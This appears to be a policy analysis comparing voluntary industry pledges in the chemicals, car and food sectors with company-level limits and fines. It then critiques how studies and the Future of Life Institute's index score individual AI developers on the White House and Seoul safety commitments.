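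From 1998, each member had to set at least one performance goal and report its progress publicly. In June 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on some aspects of their performance and send them the ranking. Companies could then compare themselves with their competitors, but the public still could not compare companies.

The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quoted a defender of Responsible Care who said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. In 2005 the industry association began requiring an outside body to certify that each member met the Responsible Care standard.

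Two studies used this change to test whether certification improved members' performance. Both compared members' plants with non-members' plants between 1996 and 2010, before and after the new rule. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, used emissions data from 821 plants, corrected for self-selection with instrumental variables, and found no statistically discernible effect on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined 1,136 plants from 566 companies and found no statistically significant effect on accidents.

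These results suggest that outside certification is not enough to restore individual effort, but they do not prove that it achieved nothing. Many members had already had a voluntary review, so the new rule's start date may not mark a large change for them. Accidents are also rare, which makes a modest improvement hard to detect. If certifiers mainly checked management systems, as the voluntary reviewers had done, a company could pass without reducing its emissions.

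The programme still has third-party audits. 3E's *The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program* says more than 150 companies took part in 2023, and reports declines in certain emissions and in employee injury and illness rates. Without a comparison with non-members, these declines cannot be attributed to the programme. Emissions also fell in the 1990s, when members were doing no better than other companies.

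### Stricter rules in other trade associations

There were other codes like Responsible Care, and some associations were willing to expel members. Nash compared the monitoring and sanctions in four US trade codes as they stood around 2000.

| Industry and code | Who had to take part | Outside verification | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical manufacturers: Responsible Care | All association members | Optional | Disclosure to other members |
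| Chemical distributors: Responsible Distribution Process | All association members | Mandatory | Expulsion |
| Forestry and paper: Sustainable Forestry Initiative | All association members | Optional | Expulsion |
| Textiles: Encouraging Environmental Excellence | Volunteers, about a third of members | None yet | Peer pressure |

The chemical distributors, which deliver manufacturers' products to customers, went furthest in disciplining members. Their association suspended several companies that missed the first deadline for self-assessment in 1992. In 1995 it expelled three companies that refused to send their environmental policies to an outside verifier, and it later expelled nine more that refused to allow on-site audits. It did not publish the names, so customers could not easily tell an expelled company from one that had never joined.

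The distributors had a commercial reason to accept stricter rules. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check the distributors they used, so a distributor with several suppliers faced a different audit from each. Many distributors preferred a single independent audit that all their suppliers might accept.

A group of 18 manufacturers wanted more than proof that distributors had the right procedures on paper, so they paid for additional inspections of distributors that handled especially hazardous chemicals. Inspectors looked at how workers actually unloaded trucks, and manufacturers could read the reports before signing or renewing contracts. A distributor could therefore lose business because of its own poor practices, regardless of the industry's average standard.

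Nash suggests that codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on their trading partners in this way. A bank or hospital that buys AI services could put similar pressure on a developer by making an inspection a condition of the contract. But Nash compared the associations' rules, not their members' pollution or accidents, and she called for studies of whether distributors under the stricter code performed better.

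## Industry-wide targets compared with company-by-company targets

Responsible Care gave every chemical company the same list of practices to adopt, while European carmakers set a single target for the whole industry. In July 1998, the European Automobile Manufacturers Association (ACEA) committed to cutting the average carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of its members' new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, 25% below the 1995 level. Eleven companies supported the commitment, including BMW, Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen, but none had its own target.

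### An agreement without company shares

ACEA's text appears in an annex to the European Commission's *Implementing the Community Strategy to Reduce CO2 Emissions from Cars* (1998). The association made the promise, and its members agreed only to make "every endeavour to contribute". In its *Commission Recommendation of 5 February 1999 on the reduction of CO2 emissions* (1999), the Commission then asked members to "collectively achieve" the target. Associations of Japanese and Korean carmakers made similar promises, with a deadline of 2009.

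The Commission and ACEA were to monitor the collective result jointly. Under ACEA's terms, the Commission's official reports would not include individual companies' results, "to avoid competition being distorted". A market research firm sold the figures for each company, but the public had no official way of learning which companies were behind.

The European Parliament had wanted legal limits from the start, and the Commission backed the agreement with a threat to propose a law if ACEA missed the target or made too little progress by 2003. But the Commission would first consider whether the failure was due to factors for which ACEA could not be held accountable, which gave ACEA a possible excuse. A law would also apply to every carmaker, including those that had done their part, and group penalties of this kind can allow free riding.

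ACEA easily met the 2003 checkpoint. It had estimated that its average would be 165 to 170 g by then, though it insisted that this was not a commitment. The actual figure was 162.5 g. Progress then slowed, and the average fell by less than 3 g over the next three years.

### What the average concealed

*How Clean is Your Car Brand?* (2006), by the Brussels campaign group Transport and Environment, ranked the 20 brands that sold more than 150,000 cars a year in the 15 countries that belonged to the EU before 2004. The group bought the sales and emissions data and had a research institute analyse them. The report assumed that each brand should reach 140 g by its association's deadline, cutting emissions by a constant percentage each year, and calculated how much of the necessary cut the brand had made by 2005. The table shows seven of the 20 brands.

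| Brand | Average in 1997 (g/km) | Average in 2005 (g/km) | Cut | Share of the expected cut achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiat | 169 | 139 | 18% | 140% |
| Renault | 173 | 149 | 14% | 100% |
| Toyota | 189 | 163 | 14% | 76% |
| Mercedes-Benz | 223 | 185 | 17% | 59% |
| Volkswagen | 170 | 159 | 6% | 48% |
| BMW | 216 | 192 | 11% | 40% |
| Nissan | 177 | 172 | 3% | 20% |

Only Fiat, Citroën and Renault were on track. Volkswagen and Renault, the two best-selling brands, had started at almost the same level, but Renault had cut its emissions by more than twice as much.

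The ranking assumes that each carmaker had to reach 140 g, which the carmakers never agreed to. Mercedes-Benz made a larger percentage cut than Renault but came twelfth, while Renault came third, because Mercedes-Benz started much further from 140 g. WRI's *Transparency Issues with ACEA Agreement*, an analysis for investors, found that BMW and DaimlerChrysler would do better if every company cut emissions by the same percentage, while Fiat and Peugeot Citroën would do better if every company had to reach the same average.

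Starting from the 1997 figures, Fiat would have to cut emissions by 17% to reach 140 g, and BMW by 35%. If both cut emissions by 25% instead, Fiat would have to reach 127 g, but BMW only 162 g. To judge which companies failed, someone therefore has to decide each company's target as well as publish its emissions. An AI industry pledge to halve serious incidents would raise the same question of how to set each developer's target, since a developer with few incidents might object to halving them.

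Under either rule, though, Volkswagen and Nissan were well behind. The differences persisted a year later. Zemo's *T&amp;E study shows increasing CO2 divide between European car makers* (2007) reported that in 2006 the French and Italian groups cut their average emissions by 1.6%, while those of the German groups rose by 0.6%. ACEA's average fell by only 0.3 g that year, which hid the fact that some members were moving in opposite directions.

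Transport and Environment, which had predicted the agreement's failure since before it was signed, blamed that failure partly on secrecy. It argued that brands had no reputation to protect because the public did not know how they were doing. Secrecy applied equally to Renault and Volkswagen, so it cannot explain why one did so much better than the other, but it may explain why the one that lagged felt little pressure to catch up.

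### A limit and a fine for each company

The Commission announced in February 2007 that it would propose legislation. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) kept an industry-wide aim, an average of 130 g, but turned it into a separate limit for each manufacturer. The limit depends on the weight of the cars a company sells. Reynaert (2020), in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, gives the formula as roughly

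limit = 130 + 0.046 × (average weight in kg − 1,370).

In 2009, BMW's cars weighed 1,526 kg on average, which gave the company a limit of 137 g of CO2 per km, while Fiat's weighed 1,134 kg, for a limit of 119 g. France and Italy, whose companies make lighter cars, had wanted the same limit for every company, while Germany had pressed for a limit that rose steeply with weight.

The limits applied to 65% of each company's new cars in 2012, rising to all of them from 2015. A company that exceeded its limit had to pay a fine for every car it sold that year. The first gram over the limit cost €5 per car, the second €15, the third €25 and each further gram €95. From 2019, every gram cost €95.

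The fines could be large. The European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010) shows that Volkswagen-brand cars averaged 150.7 g of CO2 per km in 2009, when their limit would have been 131 g. If the 2015 rules had applied that year, without the regulation's allowances, the fine would have been about €1,630 per car, or €2.6 billion for the 1.6 million cars sold.

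The regulation also reversed the old secrecy. From October 2011, the Commission had to publish each manufacturer's limit and actual average every year.

Manufacturers may still choose to be judged together by forming a pool, which complies if its combined average emissions are low enough. A company with cleaner cars can therefore offset one with dirtier cars. But the pool must name a manager who will pay any fine, and the public register still lists figures for each member. Companies also choose their own partners, which gives each a reason to examine the others' figures first. Competition law lets them share only their average emissions, their limits and the number of cars they have registered.

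### Emissions before and after the change

The European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach to reduce CO2* (2010) confirmed that ACEA had missed its target by 12.3 g. The table gives official averages in grams per kilometre. ACEA's figures include a 0.7% correction for a change in the test. The figures for 2010 to 2012 come from the European Environment Agency.

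| Year | ACEA members | All new cars in the EU | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 169.2 | 172.2 | |
| 2001 | 167.0 | 169.7 | |
| 2002 | 164.4 | 167.2 | |
| 2003 | 162.5 | 165.5 | Checkpoint of the voluntary agreement |
| 2004 | 160.7 | 163.4 | |
| 2005 | 160.0 | 162.4 | |
| 2006 | 159.7 | 161.3 | Campaigners publish results by brand |
| 2007 | 157.0 | 158.7 | Commission announces legislation |
| 2008 | 152.3 | 153.6 | ACEA's deadline |
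| 2009 | 145.1 | 145.7 | Regulation adopted |
| 2010 | – | 140.3 | |
| 2011 | – | 135.7 | Yearly official list by manufacturer becomes compulsory |
| 2012 | – | 132.2 | First year in which fines apply |

The average for all new cars fell by about 1.2% a year between 2000 and 2007, and by about 3.6% a year over the next five years.

Even the slower fall before 2007 was only partly due to better engineering. Diesel cars, which emit less CO2 than petrol cars but more of some other pollutants, rose from 31% to 52% of sales. At 2000 emission levels, that change alone would have lowered the average by about 3.6 g, roughly a quarter of the total fall.

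The three associations' results fit the prediction that larger groups dilute effort more. Between 2000 and 2007, average emissions fell by 12.5% for the Korean association (Hyundai and Kia), by 11% for the nine Japanese companies, and by 7% for ACEA's ten or so members. But three cases are weak evidence, and the smaller groups also started with higher emissions, which gave them more room to improve.

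### Other explanations for the faster fall

The recession may have contributed to the sharp drop in emissions in 2009, since people with less money buy smaller cars, but it doesn't explain why emissions kept falling. The Commission thought that the crisis, along with government payments to people who scrapped old cars, might account for some of the fall in 2008 and 2009. The average new car became 36 kg lighter in 2009. But by 2011, according to the European Environment Agency, the average weight was back at its 2007 level, and emissions were 23 g lower than in 2007.

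Fuel prices don't explain the timing of the fall in new-car emissions well. Oil prices peaked in mid-2008 and then fell sharply, yet the largest yearly drop in emissions came in 2009. Expensive fuel should also lead people to buy smaller or less powerful cars, but in the seven large markets that Reynaert studied, new cars became slightly heavier, larger and more powerful between 2007 and 2011, while their official emissions fell by 14%. American drivers faced the same swings in oil prices, but emissions from new cars in the United States fell by only 3% up to 2009 and then stopped falling.

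National taxes are harder to rule out. Many EU governments began to tax cars according to their emissions after 2007, and France gave buyers of clean cars a bonus and charged buyers of dirty ones. Between 2007 and 2009, average emissions fell by 20.7 g in Denmark and 15.9 g in France, but by only 2.1 g in Poland, and they rose by 1.3 g in the Czech Republic. Because the same companies sell cars across the EU, the new EU limits alone would probably have led to similar reductions everywhere. Incomes and scrapping payments also varied between these countries, but the contrast suggests that national conditions mattered a great deal.

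No company paid a fine before 2012, so the fines could have affected earlier emissions only if companies expected them. This is plausible because companies plan new cars years ahead and the sums were large. Reynaert calculates that a company that stayed at the average of 146 g would eventually have owed €1,280 per car, when the average car cost €22,250. But most companies met their limits by 2011, four years before they had to comply in full. Reynaert suggests that national taxes and EU limits together might explain why they moved so early.

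These dates also cannot show whether naming companies would have been enough. Transport and Environment published its ranking in October 2006, and the Commission announced legislation four months later, so any response to shame over the ranking and any response to fear of fines would have appeared in the same years.

### Laboratory results and the road

Much of the improvement appeared only in laboratory tests and not in customers' cars. The official test used one specially prepared car, and companies could lower its emissions by taping over gaps in the bodywork, fitting special tyres or using software that recognised the test.

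Reynaert compared official emissions ratings with estimates of emissions on the road, based on drivers' odometer readings and fuel purchases. He held weight, size and power constant, so that selling smaller cars would not count as better technology. In the official ratings, the annual rate of technological improvement rose by about 2.4 percentage points after 2007. On the road, it rose by only about 0.7 points. He concluded that gaming of the test accounted for 70% of the extra improvement and real technology for 30%.

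Other estimates also show the gap growing but differ on its size. VoxEU's *The welfare impact of emission standards on the EU automobile market* reports that the gap between official and actual fuel use was small and fairly stable for cars built before 2007, but averaged more than 50% for models from 2014. Transport and Environment's *Ending the cheating and collusion* puts the gap at 9% in 2000 and 42% in 2017. By its figures, emissions from new cars fell by 31% in the laboratory over that period but by only 10% on the road.

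Individual limits strengthened both the incentive to improve the cars and the incentive to cheat. Under the old agreement, a company that manipulated its test results would have spent money to improve an industry average that nobody traced to it. Once it had its own limit and faced its own fine, it had much to gain from a better test result, whether or not the car was cleaner.

Reynaert also built a model of the car market to separate the regulation's effect from those of taxes and the recession. In the model, the regulation cut actual emissions by 5%, although it was meant to cut them by 18%. A single limit for all companies, regardless of how heavy their cars were, would have cut them by 11%, partly because companies would also have changed their prices to sell more low-emission cars. In a summary for MIT, Reynaert says that a test closer to real driving would have saved much more CO2,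 though cars would have cost more.

The results of such a model depend on its assumptions about what buyers want and what technology costs. But the model and the road data both indicate that individual limits made cars improve faster than they had under the voluntary agreement, though by much less than the official averages suggest.

### A target of 1.5 trillion calories

In 2010, 16 American food and drink companies promised through an industry body, the Healthy Weight Commitment Foundation, to remove 1.5 trillion calories a year from the products they sold by 2015. The companies included Coca-Cola, PepsiCo, Kellogg and Nestlé's US business. As with the carmakers, the target applied to their combined total, and no company had to remove a particular share.

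Researchers at the University of North Carolina evaluated the pledge with funding from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, an independent charity. In *The Healthy Weight Commitment Foundation Pledge*, Ng, Slining and Popkin (2014) found that the companies sold 60.4 trillion calories in 2007 and 54 trillion in 2012. The reduction of 6.4 trillion, or 78 calories per American per day, was more than four times the target and came three years early.

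The size of the success is a reason to doubt how much the pledge achieved. The target was a cut of only 2.5% of the calories the companies sold in 2007. If their calorie sales had already been falling by 1% a year, they would have met it in about two and a half years without doing anything new. The baseline also came three years before the pledge, so the total includes reductions that the pledge could not have caused, some of them during a deep recession.

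In a companion study of households with children, Ng and Popkin found that calories bought from the companies had been falling before the pledge, and that the fall afterwards was no greater than expected from that trend. A company's total also falls when its customers switch to a rival outside the pledge, even if they eat as much as before.

Some of the 16 companies may still have changed their recipes, while others may simply have sold less. Readers could not tell from the published total which companies had done which, and the target was so far below the existing trend that it put no pressure on either group.

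### Sugar in England, with and without a charge

England offers a closer comparison, because the government tried two approaches to reducing sugar in the same years. In 2016 it challenged food companies to cut sugar by 20% by 2020 in products that children eat a lot of, such as biscuits, cereals and chocolate. Taking part was voluntary, and there was no penalty for falling short. Progress reports gave averages for each type of food and figures for many leading brands, so outsiders could identify some of the companies that had done little.

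In 2022, the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities published the final progress report, which found that shops' own products and manufacturers' brands contained 3.5% less sugar per 100 g in 2020 than in 2015. Sugar fell by more than 10% in breakfast cereals and yogurts but barely changed in chocolate.

The government instead put a levy on soft drinks, which it announced in March 2016 and introduced across the UK in April 2018. At first, producers and importers paid 18 pence a litre for drinks with at least 5 g of sugar per 100 ml, and 24 pence for those with at least 8 g. Each company paid for its own drinks, and a producer that cut a drink's sugar below 5 g per 100 ml paid nothing on it, whatever its rivals did.

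According to the same report, the sugar content of drinks covered by the levy fell by 46% between 2015 and 2020. The total sugar sold in them fell by about a third, even though people bought more of the drinks.

The contrast is partly due to the products, because a manufacturer can replace the sugar in a drink with sweetener, but sugar also gives a biscuit its bulk and texture. Some drinks companies had also been cutting sugar before the announcement. However, there is evidence for the levy's effect that doesn't depend on the comparison with food. Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues (2020) found that by February 2019, the share of drinks with enough sugar to attract the levy was about 34 percentage points lower than the trend before the announcement would have predicted. Much of the change came before any company had paid, as it had with the carmakers.

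The levy was also harder to get around than the car regulation. A drink contains the same amount of sugar in a laboratory as in a kitchen, so a company could not easily reduce its bill without reducing the sugar.

### Naming companies and making them pay

Two of these cases, Transport and Environment's ranking of car brands and the brand figures in England's sugar programme, made results easier to attribute to individual brands without adding a penalty. The announcement of a law followed the ranking too soon to isolate the ranking's effect. The sugar programme ran for years and achieved less than a fifth of its target, which suggests that published figures alone are a weak incentive where improvement is expensive and customers like the product as it is.

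The car regulation and the drinks levy both identified the responsible company and charged it money, so their larger effects cannot show how much each step contributed. However, a government must identify the responsible company before it can charge it.

| Case | Target | Level of measurement | Consequence of failure | Result | Strength of causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmakers' agreement, 1998 | Average of 140 g/km by 2008 | Association | Threat of a law for all | 152.3 g/km | Weak: no comparison group, and a shift to diesel |
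| Ranking of car brands, 2006 | None of its own; applied 140 g/km to each brand | Brand | Bad publicity | Effect unknown | Very weak: legislation announced four months later |
| Car regulation, 2009 | Average of 130 g/km by 2015, with a limit for each company | Manufacturer or voluntary pool | Fine per car and gram | All companies complied by 2014, but much of the extra improvement was gaming | Moderate: road data and a market model, but taxes changed too |
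| US calorie pledge, 2010 | 1.5 trillion fewer calories by 2015 | Total for 16 companies | None | 6.4 trillion fewer by 2012 | Weak: no greater than the earlier trend predicted |
| England's sugar programme, 2016 | 20% less sugar by 2020 | Type of food, with figures for leading brands | None | 3.5% less | Weak for any effect, but a clear miss |
| UK soft drinks levy, 2018 | No fixed target; charge starts at 5 g per 100 ml | Each producer's or importer's drinks | Charge per litre | 46% less sugar per 100 ml by 2020 | Fairly strong: sharp break from the earlier trend |

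## How AI companies are scored one by one on shared commitments

Nobody was assigned to check which companies kept the White House commitments, so outsiders have tried to do it themselves. Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen signatories. The Future of Life Institute grades leading developers twice a year on their safety practices, including what they have done about the commitments they made in Seoul.

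### Thirty yes-or-no questions

Wang and colleagues took the wording of their 30 yes-or-no indicators directly from the White House text. For example, the commitment to red-team models became three questions: whether the company's own staff test its models, whether outside experts do, and whether the tests cover every risk on the White House list, from biological weapons to models that copy themselves. Each yes earned one point, so the maximum was 30 points per company and 480 for all sixteen combined.

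The researchers counted only what companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They collected policies, blog posts and technical reports by hand, then used an AI search tool to look for anything they had missed. For questions about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Meta's Llama 3.3.

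Two of the researchers scored all 480 items separately and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. The whole team then discussed the other 117 and settled on a score for each. The researchers call the initial agreement substantial, but two people scoring yes or no by coin toss would agree about half the time. If each scorer answered yes about as often as yes appears in the final scores, their agreement beyond chance was roughly 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which a common convention describes as moderate.

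Each company has about seven disputed items, each worth 3.3 percentage points. If the team had settled all of them by tossing coins, a company's score would typically have moved by four or five points. OpenAI's one-item lead over Anthropic therefore means little, but differences of 30 points or more are much too large to come from these disputes.

### What an average of 53% hides

The average score was 53.3%, but individual companies' scores varied widely. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83.3%, while Apple met four, or 13.3%. (The conference version by Wang and colleagues gives the average as 54% in its abstract but 53.3% in its results.)

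| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| All signatories | 16 | 53.3% |
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| Signed in July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 74.4% |
| Non-members | 10 | 40.7% |

Early signatories did better than later ones, and Forum members did better than non-members, but these are largely the same finding because the seven companies that signed in July 2023 were the Forum's six members and Inflection. Inflection scored 36.7%, below the average for the companies that signed two months later.

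A small part of the members' lead comes from the scoring itself. Forum membership earned all six companies one point for sharing information with other companies and another for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. Without these two questions, members average 72.6% and non-members 42.1%, which narrows the gap from about 34 percentage points to 31.

The rest of the gap may have existed before anyone joined. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in the same month they signed the White House commitments, and there are no earlier scores to compare. They already had well-known models and could afford the bug bounties, training programmes and long technical reports that earn points. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better.

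Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024, seven months before the cut-off for evidence, and each scored 66.7%. The four founders averaged 78.3%. Longer membership might explain the difference, and the Forum has published technical reports intended partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments. But the founders may have been more careful from the start. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to score the same companies before and after they joined and compare them with similar companies that stayed out, as others have done with chemical plants.

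The scores don't show that signing the White House commitments in 2023 changed what companies did. Meta earned two points for a climate research partnership and a free deep learning course, both documented in 2022. Salesforce's point for protecting children rests on a source from 2019. These activities may well deserve credit as good conduct, but the pledge did not cause them.

The average score for a single commitment can hide as much variation as the overall average. Companies averaged 64% on public reporting. All sixteen had described what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, but only five had reported safety evaluations that met the researchers' standard. Free riding would produce this pattern, since a developer gains customers by describing its model's abilities, whereas much of the benefit of publishing safety results may go to rivals and the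 public.

### Points for duties that do not apply

Companies scored highest on the commitment to mark AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92.2%. The 16 companies each faced four questions on this subject and together earned 59 of 64 possible points. But the flagship models of eight companies produced neither sound nor images, so those companies passed all four questions automatically. Amazon's flagship produced images but no sound, so Amazon passed one question automatically.

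Of the 59 points, 33 were automatic. Companies earned the other 26 on the 31 items that applied to them, a rate of 83.9%. Wang and colleagues give this same figure for the eight companies whose models produce sound or images. Apple accounts for four of the five failures and Stability AI for the other. Even without the automatic points, companies did better on this commitment than on any other.

Giving points for duties that do not apply to a company matters more for Palantir. The researchers did not consider it a developer of frontier models, so they also gave it all three points for protecting model weights. In total, 7 of its 14 points were for duties that did not apply to it. It earned the other 7 on the remaining 23 questions, a score of 30%.

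The paper gives two averages for weight protection, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results, probably also because of Palantir. The higher figure includes Palantir's three automatic points, and the lower one is the average if Palantir gets none. Weight protection has the lowest average of the eight commitments on either figure.

Other companies lost points where a commitment hardly applied to them or to the model assessed. Inflection scored zero on whether it had included AI systems in an existing bug bounty programme, although it had no such programme. Meta scored zero on all three questions about protecting weights. The commitment covers only proprietary and unreleased weights, but the researchers judged Meta by Llama 3.3, whose weights it gives away. The questions were still relevant to Meta, which presumably had unreleased models to protect, but Llama 3.3 was a poor model to judge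 it by.

One could instead remove questions that don't apply from both the points a company earns and the maximum it could earn. Removing the 36 automatic passes this way lowers the overall average from 53.3% to 49.5%. The drop is larger for companies outside the Forum, whose average falls from 40.7% to 33.8%, than for members, whose average falls from 74.4% to 73.7%.

### How the AI Safety Index works

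For the Summer 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine developers until 3 June 2026. It used 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing and "existential safety", which means preparing for AI that could match or exceed human abilities and escape control.

For each indicator, the institute's staff compile what they know about every company, including safety test results and reports by journalists. Seven outside experts then read the files and give each company letter grades by area, though not every expert grades every area. The indicators carry no points, so the experts decide for themselves how much weight each one deserves within its area. The institute averages the experts' grades for each area, then averages the six area results to get the overall score.

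The grades follow an absolute standard, so every company could in principle get an A, but none did better than C+. The table also shows what each company had done about the promise it made in Seoul to publish a safety framework.

| Company | Overall score (A+ is 4.3) | Overall grade | Seoul promise to publish a framework | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Signed, published | B− |
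| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Signed, published | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Signed, published | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Signed, published | C− |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.88 | D− | Signed, not published | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | Did not sign | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | Signed, published | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | Did not sign | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Signed, not published | F |

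The letter grades make some differences look larger than they are. Alibaba Cloud passed and xAI failed, although their scores are closer together than Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Anthropic was 0.04 short of a B−. The institute's table gives OpenAI a C, but one passage of the text gives it a C+ for the same score of 2.28.

The institute also sent every company a survey of 35 questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, and they took the top five places. Their answers gave the experts more evidence to credit, and taking part is itself one of the 37 indicators. Companies with better safety practices may also be more willing to describe them. As with Forum membership, the ranking alone cannot show which explanation is right.

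### Credit for signing and credit for keeping a promise

The Seoul commitments are one of ten indicators under information sharing. If an expert weighted all ten equally, the commitments would account for a sixtieth of a company's overall score. The institute's file records whether each company signed, whether it published a framework and how far it has put the framework into practice.

Seven of the nine companies signed. By June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, five of these had published a framework, but Z.ai and Mistral had not. The file describes the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. For Anthropic, it cites the company's own survey answer. The institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and must assume that official reports are truthful.

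The index gives some credit for signing alone. For safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute says the four companies without a framework earned credit only for "signing" relevant safety commitments, although it adds that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also gained slightly from having dedicated safety teams. It does not say which commitments counted. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had not signed the Seoul text, so their credit for signing must have come from other commitments.

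The grades don't show whether a company kept its promise. Mistral promised a framework and did not publish one, while DeepSeek never made the promise in Seoul, but both received an F. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud differ in the same way, and both received a D−. The grades are meant to measure how well a company manages risk, and a missing framework is equally unhelpful whether or not the company promised one. Readers have to check the appendix table on the Seoul commitments to learn which companies broke their promise.

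Scores for the Seoul signatories can disagree because they measure different things. METR's list records only whether a company has published a framework, and by that measure Anthropic and xAI are equal. The institute's experts judged the frameworks' content, giving Anthropic a B− and xAI a D. They used indicators from SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation, on how companies identify risks, set measurable thresholds, reduce the risks and assign responsibility for them.

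According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI has no procedure that connects crossing a threshold with a decision about releasing the model. A company can therefore keep its Seoul promise to publish a framework even if the framework commits it to very little.

Group-level results can also appear in ratings of individual companies. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities in frontier AI. In February 2026 the Forum announced that its members had shared such information, but it did not say which companies had done so or what kind of incident was involved. The institute's file repeats this statement under both Anthropic and OpenAI, although the statement does not show whether either company shared anything.

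The points for Forum membership have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues gave each member a point for sharing information with other companies because the Forum "facilitates" it, without evidence of what that member had contributed. All sixteen signatories got an even easier point for belonging to a consortium set up by the US government's AI Safety Institute, so that point doesn't help distinguish between them.

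### Silence and justified secrecy

A company may get a zero in the White House scoring because it disclosed too little, even if it kept the commitment. Google, for example, received no point for storing its model weights securely because the researchers found no information about security in the training of its Gemini models, which is weak evidence that Google leaves the weights unprotected.

Suppose 80 of 100 companies protect their model weights, but only half of those 80 publish evidence of it. If the point depends on published evidence, 40 companies get it and 60 get a zero, even though 40 of those 60 protect their weights. A reader who took a zero to mean that a company was careless would be wrong about two-thirds of the companies that got one.

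Wang and colleagues think it fair to judge companies on what they disclose, even though the companies had not promised to publish evidence about their security. Their reasons are that the commitments were public and prominent, and that companies had said they favoured transparency. Companies can also raise their scores by publishing more. These are good reasons to rate disclosure, but the scores do not measure how safely companies behave.

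Secrecy is sometimes justified, since a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could help a thief. The researchers accept this but note that, for each of the three questions on weight protection, at least one company had published enough to earn the point. A company can say it has a programme for detecting disloyal staff without explaining how the programme works. Most of the sixteen companies could probably have disclosed more at little risk.

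The Future of Life Institute does not assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because companies rarely disclose it. This avoids mistaking a discreet company for a careless one, but it leaves out a commitment that all sixteen White House signatories made, and the one on which they averaged lowest in the other scoring. Anyone who scores companies from public documents has to either risk that mistake or leave the commitment out.

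A lack of reported problems can also count in a company's favour. When assessing how DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral treat whistleblowers, some of the institute's experts found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation. But a company would have the same record if its staff were too frightened to complain.

### Vague promises and raters' judgment

When a promise is vague, whoever scores it has to decide what it means. Salesforce carried out 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones but earned none of the three points for red-teaming. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the internal exercises covered the required kinds of risk, and too little information to judge the external ones. Nvidia, Cohere and Stability AI each earned the point for outside testing by taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. Each decision has a published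 reason, but it is far from obvious that Salesforce had done less than these three companies.

The standard for reporting a model's limitations seems uneven. Google earned the point for a short section at the end of a technical report, and Cohere earned it for listing the languages its model supported. OpenAI did not earn it, because its document on o1 described several safety problems but did not cover the model's limitations comprehensively.

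The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even if a company did something contradictory elsewhere. For example, they gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They doubted whether commitments as broad as "protecting children" were meaningful.

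Companies interpreted the commitments in their own favour. Meta said it had met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited a bug bounty programme whose terms did not specify whether it covered the company's AI systems. Without an agreed interpretation, a company can dispute a low score and the researchers cannot prove the company wrong.

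The choice of weights affects the ranking too. Wang and colleagues gave every question one point, so public reporting, which has seven questions, counts more than three times as much as outside reporting of weaknesses, which has two. If all eight commitments counted equally, the average would fall to 49%, and Microsoft would overtake Google for third place. OpenAI would still be first and Apple last. Because the researchers published every score with a reason, anyone who disagrees with the weights or a particular score can recalculate the result.

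The Future of Life Institute keeps each expert's grades for its AI Safety Index confidential and does not report how closely the experts agreed. A company could get a C because every expert gave it a C, or because half gave it an A and half an F, and readers can't tell which. Confidentiality may let experts grade more frankly, but it hides how much a company's grade depends on who was on the panel.

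Expert reviewers can also apply a concern to one company and not to others. The institute reports that several developers now seek military work, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral. But the reviewers explicitly weighed military use only when they graded Anthropic. Press reports had linked Anthropic's models to a strike on a school, which may be a good reason to judge the company more harshly, but the companies' grades for current harms are then not fully comparable.

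### Whose idea of safety the grades reflect

Existential safety counts for a sixth of the overall score, enough to change a company's grade. The institute highlighted it because many experts consider it urgent, while acknowledging that the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address it. Anthropic's D+ in this area corresponds to an average of at least 1.3 but less than 1.7. Its other five areas alone average about 2.9, a B−. Someone who considers loss of control over AI unlikely could reasonably put Anthropic a grade higher than the index does, and someone who considers it the main danger could put it much lower.

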